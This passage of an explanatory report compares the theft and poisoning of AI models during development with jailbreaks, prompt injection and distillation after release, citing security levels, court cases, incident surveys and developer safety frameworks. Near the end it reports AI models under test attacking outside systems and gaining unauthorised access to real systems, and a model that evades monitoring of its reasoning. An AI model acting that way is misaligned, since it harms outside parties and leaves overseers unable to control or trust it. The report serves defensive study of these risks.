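| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
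| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

A state that already has the tools and a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about can reuse them for much less than these budgets, so the budgets are not estimates of what a theft would cost.

RAND's experts largely agreed about what levels 1 and 2 require, but they disagreed much more about how to defend against states. Some thought level 3 would be enough to stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

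### Why methods are harder to guard

A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage, but a valuable method may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a phone call would have been enough to leak the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Methods also exist in many places, including code, slides, chat messages and researchers' memories.

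Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal a developer's methods. Six were new, including theft through former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources, including staff who say too much at a conference or party without meaning harm.

A developer can gain a lot by stealing a competitor's methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that acquired 16 months of a competitor's improvements could match its own old results with a quarter of the computing, and could use the same methods in later models. But it would still need its own chips, data and engineers, and some methods are valuable for only weeks before others discover them independently.

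### The public cases

RAND knew of one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had irreversibly leaked. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted it online about a week later. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had already shared copies outside its own servers, so we can learn little from these leaks about how well those servers would withstand an intruder.

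Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, committed the best-documented theft of technical secrets from an AI developer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, for taking thousands of pages of confidential material, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets concerned Google's AI supercomputers and would have helped a competitor build the machines that train a model, but they did not include a trained model. Ding had founded a company in China in 2023 that proposed to train large models.

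In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions and entered acquittals because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The seven theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, whereas Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. The case shows that an employee with a business plan can take a great deal, but it is no longer good evidence of state spying.

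A second insider case is still before the courts. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in the company's executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the recorder had been there for about two days, and that prosecutors accuse an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025 of planting it. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that officials describe this as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9.

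OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). This is only partly reassuring, because a microphone would be more likely to capture methods or business plans than weights.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems, through flaws in commercial software that several companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral sells AI security tools and was founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. The agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced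 models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or the weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

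The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in everyday office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the bounty's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post and considered the problem significant. He said every company struggles to control outside software, but Anthropic could have done better.

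Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs its customers' trust, so each has a reason to slant its account. Neither account contains any sign that the agents came close to the weights. However, the Slack conversations may matter more than the rest of the business data, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect methods to leak through internal messages, among other places. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether these messages contained any methods.

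### How well protected are developers now?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on unreleased models, puts the leading developers at roughly level 3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable criminals too. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because developers publish few details of their defences.

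The disagreement may be partly about what the developers are protecting. A company could guard its weights at level 3 and its office systems much less well, as the Cathedral intrusion suggests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions similar lapses, none of which involved weights. For example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and Anthropic accidentally released the source code for Claude Code in March 2026.

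There is less disagreement about the threat from states. Anthropic's own security standard of 2025 did not promise to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, Sella Nevo of RAND wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Anthropic has since adopted some measures close to level 4, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants drawing up a standard for level 5.

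### What a thief gains that a distiller doesn't

A distiller gets only some of a model's abilities, while a thief with the weights gets the model itself.

| | Stealing weights | Stealing methods | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The whole model | No model, but knowledge that can improve many | Selected abilities, often imperfectly |
| Main costs | The break-in or insider, then chips to run the model | Perhaps one conversation, then the full cost of training | Queries, then training a capable student |
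| Chance of detection | Uncertain; low for a skilled state | Very low if the method leaks in conversation | High for a large campaign, though bans may only delay it |
| Safeguards | The thief can remove them | The thief decides whether to add any | The student lacks the original's external filters and may not learn its refusals |

For a company that already trains large models, distillation is probably much cheaper than a break-in. On the assumptions used earlier, the answers to MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would have cost about $390,000. A criminal group might spend that much or more on a break-in and get nothing. But a successful thief avoids the cost of training and needs only the chips to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

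A distiller has to send a very large number of requests to the developer's own servers, where the developer can look for patterns, while a thief has to escape notice only until the copy is complete. RAND points out that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Insiders can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying files in May 2022, more than a year before Google questioned him. Late detection does more harm after a theft because the developer can't take back the weights, whereas it can limit the damage from distillation by banning the distiller halfway through a campaign.

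Stealing a model and training a student model on its outputs both give the attacker a model that the original developer can't monitor. The stolen model is more dangerous if it has abilities that a student would learn only partly. A thief can also take models that customers can't query. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that developers keep versions without safeguards for testing, and some that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief who took one of these would have no refusals to remove.

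A stolen model goes out of date. A distiller can switch to a newer version as soon as it comes out, as MiniMax did with Claude, whereas a thief would have to break in again. Stolen methods may stay useful longer, since a developer that steals them can apply them to several generations of its own models.

### Protections and their cost to research

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some said that a developer can't secure the weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A partial solution is to let staff use a model through software that returns results but prevents them from copying the weights. This suits most work, but researchers who study a model's inner workings may need more direct access, and would have to wait for approval or work in a more restricted environment.

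Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave their network, because the weights are so large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, copying it would take about six months, which gives the developer far more time to notice. The limit doesn't protect the developer's methods, because a page of notes could still be sent in a fraction of a second.

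The experts also disagreed about whether such limits would obstruct legitimate use. A public service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of text, twice the size of the model in this example, so a cap on total traffic would be useless. A cap on each server could work much better. If 10,000 servers shared the load equally, each would need to send only 400 megabytes a day, and copying the model through one of them at that rate would take more than 13 years. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic already restricts outgoing data at the network level, whereas RAND's level 4 calls for hardware to enforce the limit.

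Confidential computing also uses hardware to protect weights while a model is running. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even an administrator who controls the server shouldn't be able to read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as a next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Level 5 goes further and keeps weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. Engineers could not plug in an outside device to diagnose a fault, even if an important service had stopped working.

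Protecting methods would disrupt research more, because the developer has to restrict people as well as files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments, so that no single employee can give away everything. But compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. At level 4, the recommended measures include strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places and a duty to report relationships. Level 5 adds on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work.

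The experts in that study mostly accepted that strong measures against states were necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption. Nevo adds that a developer that takes on this expense and disruption may fall behind competitors that don't.

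## Which kind of attack is likelier, and which does more harm?

The public record contains many more attacks on deployed models than on models in development. That doesn't show which kind does more harm, because total harm depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. The evidence on both is much better for deployed models.

### The same measures for both

The table compares the most familiar attacks on deployed models with the two main attacks during development.

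| Measure | Jailbreak or prompt injection | Poisoning | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can try | Anyone with an account, or who can put text where an agent will read it | Anyone who can publish web text; for fine-tuning data, mainly staff and contractors | Staff, suppliers and anyone able to break in |
| Skill needed | Little for a known method, a lot for a new one | Moderate, plus luck in getting past filters | High for an intruder, little for a well-placed insider |
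| Cost of an attempt | Often cents | Low for web text, but with months of waiting | Up to about $1 million for a criminal group, more for a state |
| Chance of detection | Low for one attempt, high for thousands | Low once the text is in the training data | Uncertain; low for a skilled state |
| Reach of one success | Usually one conversation, account or agent | Potentially every user of the model | Anyone the thief uses the model against |
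| Persistence | Until the developer blocks the method | Until retraining, though later training may weaken it | As long as the model is useful |
| Repair | Days or weeks, but leaked data stays leaked | Weeks or months of retraining | None |

Attacks on deployed models are common because many people can try them with few resources. A single successful attack during development could still do more harm than thousands after release, because it can affect more people and is harder to repair.

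Web poisoning only partly fits this pattern. Its delayed payoff explains the lack of confirmed cases in leading models better than a shortage of potential attackers does, since about as many people can publish a web page as can attempt a prompt injection. Someone who plants text today may wait a year to find out whether a model learned from it, while a criminal with a stolen password can make money the same day. Distillation is another exception, because it needs only query access but produces a copy that nobody can take back.

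An attacker may gain more by controlling the software around an agent than by controlling the text it reads. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran agents based on five recent models through them. Malicious or altered tools led to harm in 49% to 73% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 28% for planted instructions. But the incidents also differed in other ways, and a real attacker would first have to get someone to install the tool.

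### What practitioners feared before ChatGPT

For an early Microsoft study of what companies worried about, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Most of the organisations were large, 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and none was a start-up.

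Each organisation chose the one attack that would affect it most. Data poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model stealing with six. But the answers split almost evenly by stage, with 14 for attacks through training (poisoning and backdoors) and 15 for attacks on a finished model. The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Nobody chose an attack through the supply chain or other software, the route intruders used to reach Mercor, OpenAI and Mistral in 2026.

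The question was about damage, so the answers don't show which attacks the organisations thought likely. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning worried people because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon repeated their abuse. In their daily work, the organisations still put traditional security first. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

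In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked a larger group which attacks they had experienced. They recruited 139 practitioners through their own contacts, social media and online communities for an anonymous, unpaid questionnaire. Twenty-four said someone or something had got around their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of those attacks were evasion and two were poisoning.

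Even these five cases are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. The clearer poisoning case was an attack by people with authorised access rather than strangers on the web. Employees of a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would take their jobs.

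Grosse and colleagues also asked about an attack they had made up, in which training data deletes the model that learns from it. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so concern ratings partly measure a general willingness to worry. Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not access their training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) supports them, arguing that companies may be unconcerned because they give outsiders little access to their models.

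### Newer surveys

Both studies came before ChatGPT, when few companies had a model that outsiders could give instructions to. More recent academic surveys are often small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023.

Commercial surveys are much larger but hard to reconcile. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. In the previous year, 32% had faced an attack on an AI application through its prompt, and 29% an attack on the infrastructure that runs generative AI. A Gartner analyst quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses* said that about two-thirds had seen no attack on their AI applications and about 5% had suffered a major incident.

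By contrast, 26% of the 3,001 security managers in Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning, about 18 times the share in Grosse's sample. The use of AI grew greatly between the two surveys, but it is hard to believe that a quarter of organisations had suffered such a stealthy attack and recognised it. Some managers may have counted any bad data as poisoning. ISMS.online, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance software and has an interest in high figures.

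The 2026 edition of IBM's annual data breach study, run with the Ponemon Institute, covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. Incidents involving AI models or applications affected 21% of them, up from 13% a year earlier, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost at $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The average breach of any kind cost $4.99 million.

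IBM studies only organisations that have had a breach, so the 21% doesn't measure how common these incidents are among all companies. The figure also includes many ordinary intrusions. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the most common causes of the AI incidents as compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). In the 2025 edition, the most common cause was supply-chain compromise, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

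Concern seems to have shifted towards deployment. *The Attack Surface*, a survey by the security company Darktrace, found that 61% of respondents worried about exposure of sensitive data and 51% about misuse of AI tools. Only 34% chose risks to the model's integrity, such as poisoning, and 23% chose the AI supply chain. Many companies now use models that others have trained, so it makes sense that they worry less about training. Their answers are a poor guide to what a developer such as OpenAI should worry about.

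### What incident collections count

The American non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, the best-known collection of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS catalogues attackers' methods and illustrates them with case studies. It had 33 of these in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 57 by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*.

This increase doesn't show that attacks rose by 73%, because the total depends partly on how hard contributors look for cases. MITRE collects cases from member companies and public submissions, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a project with 16 companies for more than 20 new cases. The total also includes exercises, such as one in 2020 in which Microsoft's own testers copied an internal model by querying it and used the copy to fool the original.

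ATLAS labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE also runs a scheme for sharing anonymised incidents, so participants may know of cases that the public doesn't.

The AI Incident Database covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation as well as attacks. It takes reports from journalists, users and researchers, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) describes. It will therefore contain mostly events that somebody outside the company could notice.

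Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the web for incidents involving other agents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked the reports against more detailed sources. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents had caused harm in real use. Only two of those were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, an agent doing its job had typically deleted the wrong files or acted without permission.

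The contrast suggests that researchers' demonstrations exaggerate how often criminals use prompt injection. But an agent that quietly sends a document to a stranger may leave no obvious sign, whereas a user notices a deleted database at once. The collection also can't be used to compare the two stages, because it excludes incidents that can't be reproduced without training a model, and so would omit poisoned models however common they were. It also excludes cases in which the agent's owner was malicious, which leaves out much of the misuse that providers report.

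### Why counts favour attacks on deployed models

A provider receives every request sent to its model, including failed attacks. An attacker who tries 200 wordings can leave 200 records, and a classifier may flag many of them. An attacker who plants a backdoor or steals the weights may leave no comparable records.

Suppose that 1,000 prompt injections and ten backdoors succeed each year, and that victims notice half of the injections but only 2% of the backdoors. On average, they would notice 500 injections and 0.2 backdoors a year, so most years would have no recorded backdoors. The recorded ratio would be 2,500 to one, although the true ratio is 100 to one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate for backdoors.

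For the same reason, the lack of confirmed poisoning in frontier models is only limited evidence that none has occurred. If five such models each contained a backdoor, and each backdoor had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the public knew of none. The lack of known cases is also what we would expect if there were no backdoors.

Slow attacks are also harder to investigate. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that companies may have to keep the logs required by European law for only six months, so a company could delete the evidence of a gradual attack before recognising it. The organisations in IBM's study took about that long to identify a breach, an average of 183 days, according to SecureWorld.

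Attacks on deployed models are almost certainly more frequent than attacks during development, because many more people can attempt them and have much less to lose by trying. The record misses some development attacks, but it also misses much of the misuse of deployed models, so its bias doesn't show that development attacks are more common. It is unclear how much more frequent deployment attacks are, and whether the difference outweighs the greater damage that a successful theft or poisoning could do.

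### Expected harm with invented numbers

One way to combine frequency and damage is to multiply them:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose a developer faces 10,000 attacks a year on its deployed model, each with a 0.1% chance of succeeding and doing one unit of harm. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 10 units a year. Suppose it also faces one serious attack during development every 20 years, or 0.05 a year, each with a 20% chance of succeeding and doing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from these attacks is also 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10 units a year.

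The least certain of these figures is probably how often serious attacks on development occur. Changing only that figure reverses the ranking.

| Serious attacks on development | Expected harm per year | Compared with 10 units from deployment |
|---|---|---|
| One every 100 years | 2 | Deployment is worse |
| One every 20 years | 10 | Equal |
| One every four years | 50 | Development is worse |

Experience would hardly help the developer choose between the rows. If the chance of a successful attack on development is 1% a year, as in the middle row, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. If it is 5% a year, as in the bottom row, there is still a 60% chance. But the developer would expect about ten successful attacks on its deployed model every year, so it would notice fairly quickly if that estimate was badly wrong.

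The average harm from deployment attacks can also be misleading. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 successful attacks cause one unit of harm and the other causes 5,000, perhaps because a jailbroken model gave crucial help with a weapon. The average rises to about six units, and the expected harm from deployment rises from ten units a year to 60. Rare disasters can therefore account for most of the expected harm at either stage.

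Two risks with the same average harm may also matter differently to the developer. A company might easily absorb ten units of harm every year but go bankrupt after suffering 1,000 at once, so it would have good reason to treat the rare attack as worse.

### The case for putting deployment first

Attacks on deployed models already have identifiable victims, such as the organisations that hackers broke into with Claude's help and the people who paid to chat with invented partners. Helping them doesn't require predicting future attacks. But which victims are known depends on where people have been able to look, and people attacked with a stolen model might never learn which model the attacker used.

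Attempts also take little effort and give quick feedback, so somebody will probably find any weakness. But defenders also learn from those attempts, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts found newer safeguards much harder to beat.

Successful attacks during both development and deployment do more damage as models become more capable and operators give agents access to more data and money. A more capable model is worth more to a thief, and a backdoor is more dangerous in an agent that can make payments than in a chatbot. Supporters of this view can cite growing capabilities as the main reason to expect harm from deployment attacks to keep rising relative to harm from development attacks. The most serious weakness in their case is that growing capabilities increase the harm from both.

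Limiting what an agent may do protects against both backdoors and prompt injection. These limits don't help if the model is stolen, because the thief can run it without them.

### The case for putting development first

A poisoned or stolen model could affect far more people than a single hijacked conversation, although a widely used jailbreak can also reach many people. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and in the experiments by Hu and colleagues it worked far less often when the attacker had to plant that trigger in material the agent read.

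Damage from theft is permanent, since nobody can recall a copy of the weights. This is a strong argument for guarding a model that is well ahead of its competitors, but the argument weakens as they catch up, which Anthropic expected to happen within a year for Claude Mythos Preview. Deployment attacks can also do permanent damage, because a customer's leaked medical records can't be made private again.

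States have the money and patience to attack models during development, and RAND concluded in 2024 that developers could not yet reliably stop a leading state's top-priority operation. However, Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap, reliable methods to sophisticated attacks on a model. These methods include phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise. This preference is a good reason to doubt that poisoning is common, but it says little against the risk of theft, because attackers can also use phishing and stolen credentials to reach the weights.

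Finally, developers have to protect the weights before anyone steals them, but they can often fix a jailbreak after someone finds it. The strongest objection is the lack of confirmed cases, since even the best-known leaks of weights involved copies that developers had already shared. Preparing for something that hasn't happened can be reasonable when the loss would be permanent. But as the invented example shows, the conclusion then depends heavily on a guess about how often serious attacks occur.

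### How the ranking depends on the developer and the model

Much of the disagreement disappears when the question is about a particular organisation. A business that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model has no model weights for attackers to steal and may do no training. Its main concerns are prompt injection, leaks and stolen accounts. A backdoor in the model could still harm it, but it can do little to prevent one and has much more control over what its agent is allowed to do.

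When a company trains its own model, the risk of poisoning depends partly on where the data comes from. One of Grosse's respondents thought interference very unlikely because the data came from the company's own clinical studies. A company that retrains on anonymous users' ratings every night has much more reason to worry about poisoning, even if its model is smaller and less valuable.

The model's abilities matter most for theft. If a stolen model can do no more than one that is free to download, the public loses little, though the developer might lose money. If the model is unusually good at hacking, the thief gains that skill permanently, whereas the developer can block a jailbreak. Theft is therefore a strong candidate for the worst case when a closed model has dangerous abilities that no other model has, even if jailbreaks are thousands of times more common. Theft and sabotage make up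 an even larger share of the risk before such a model is released, when outsiders have no authorised way to query it.

Publishing the weights changes the ranking again. Nobody then needs to steal or jailbreak the model, but poisoning becomes more serious because people will keep copies of a corrupted model and build others from it after the developer has withdrawn the original. The developer can best prevent harm before release, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish it.

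Public weights may matter less to a business that only uses a model. IBM found similar rates of security incidents with open-source AI and with AI from outside vendors, and many of the causes were in the surrounding software. The finding is limited to breaches at companies that use AI, so it doesn't show what criminals do with a downloaded model.

The ranking also depends on whose losses count. A scam that uses a fake dating profile may cost the model's developer almost nothing. The theft of a training method could cost the developer a great deal but do the public little harm, or even give it cheaper AI. So a company and a government could agree on all the facts about two attacks and still disagree about which is worse.

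## How do developers and governments divide their effort between the two?

Leading developers don't publish how they divide their spending between preventing misuse and protecting their model weights. Their priorities are easier to see in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model might gain and the protections the company would then apply. Governments have built several laws around these frameworks, so the companies' choices have also shaped the rules.

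### Three safety frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes most clearly between the two kinds of protection. Security mitigations keep people from stealing or altering the weights, while deployment mitigations include refusals, monitoring and account bans. The company considers both when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, where the model could contribute to severe harm without further protection. The levels for misuse cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation.

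When a model reaches one of these misuse levels, Google requires deployment mitigations for external release but not for internal use or further development, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop its own staff from misusing the model. It requires protection of the weights for both further development and release.

For all three kinds of misuse, Google recommends the second of RAND's five security levels plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological weapon are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the weights. But a more skilled group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them. Google recommends levels 3 and 4 only for models that greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research, which a thief could use to build more powerful models.

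Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers misuse and theft in one test. The test applies first to models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer should have a strong argument that neither its products nor stolen weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, Anthropic says the argument should also cover well-funded groups, and meeting that standard would probably require security close to RAND's level 4.

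These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them on its own. For the second kind of model, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025, which were not designed to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. Its original policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but Anthropic now promises less security than it thinks the second kind of model needs.

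OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the timing of protections on how dangerous a model is. OpenAI rates models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High rating means the model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical rating means it could create a new kind of threat. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical also needs them during development.

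| Developer | When safeguards against misuse apply | When protection of the weights applies | What else applies before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Before external release, once a model reaches a critical level | During further development and release, once a model reaches a critical level | Safeguards on risky internal use of models that could speed up AI research |
| Anthropic | When a model could help make chemical or biological weapons, or automate research | At the same thresholds | Public risk reports on some internal models |
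| OpenAI | Before release for a High rating in biology or cybersecurity; also during development for a Critical rating | At a High rating in any of the three areas | Safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, for a High rating in cybersecurity |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all leave themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. Google may accept weaker protection if similar public models have few safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a model rated Critical if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, but its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. Each company could end up citing the others' weak protections to justify its own.

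The companies also mostly judge their own compliance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how confident it must be that a safeguard works. A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes Google's higher security standard but finds little outside accountability.

The frameworks are a poor guide to the companies' total effort because they cover only very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dating-app scheme and most prompt injections fall far below that threshold, so developers handle them through usage policies and ordinary security work.

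### Can a model be dangerous before release?

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model just before release can be too late. Unlike most products, an AI model can hurt the public before it is released, because a thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could cause harm while working for its developer. METR therefore recommended testing models earlier, protecting them during development and telling the public more about what unreleased models can do.

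The gap between training and release can be long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered those seven months, and it might encourage a developer to keep a dangerous model for internal use.

The main reply is that release exposes a model to far more people. Suppose one person in a million would try to use a model for a mass attack. A developer with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, while a service with 500 million users would have about 500 such users. Developers can also vet their employees. Google accepts a version of this argument, since it treats a small private deployment as potentially much less risky than a public one.

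This reply is strongest for misuse and much weaker for theft, because a thief can make an unreleased model available to anyone. It also doesn't address harm that a model causes by itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, with no outside attacker involved. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences, according to Seetharaman.

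Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside evaluators use versions of its models with weaker safeguards, because testers can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Because their safeguards are weaker, these versions need to be contained. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, the company paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them with stricter isolation and live monitoring.

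The same account gives a rare figure for how a developer divides its staff. In April 2026, Anthropic began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

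Anthropic was worried about attackers who might want its new Mythos model and about the growing number of AI agents working inside the company. The 150 engineers' work doesn't fit neatly into the development or deployment stage, because customer privacy and reliable service matter after release too. Anthropic also admits that the effort did not cover outside evaluations, where its models later got into real systems.

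*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes three stages of protection: OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment (how well their behaviour matches the developer's intentions) and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse when it releases them. Some protections span more than one stage. For the September release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a system similar to its internal one to monitor all external use involving software tools for signs that the model was misbehaving.

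### The GPT-6.2 system card

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, which the company released on November 17. It includes sections on internal deployment, dangerous abilities, safeguards and threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm with a model, or how the model itself might cause it.

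OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had released a model with that rating.

The *Preparedness Framework* requires different protections for each of these ratings. The High rating in biology requires protection of the weights and, before release, safeguards against misuse. The High rating in self-improvement requires only protection of the weights, since the main concern is what someone could build with a stolen copy. The Critical rating in cybersecurity means OpenAI needed safeguards while still developing the models.

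OpenAI reports safeguards for both deployment and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists sections of OpenAI's card on refusals, jailbreaks, distillation and security controls. The card also describes stronger internal protection against malicious people and against unauthorised actions by the models. Mowshowitz says the controls on internal use are similar to those on external use, and doubts that OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks for self-improvement would be enough if the danger were serious.

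According to the card, OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they would refuse. In some tests, Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. This is a problem for public use and for internal use, where OpenAI relies on close monitoring.

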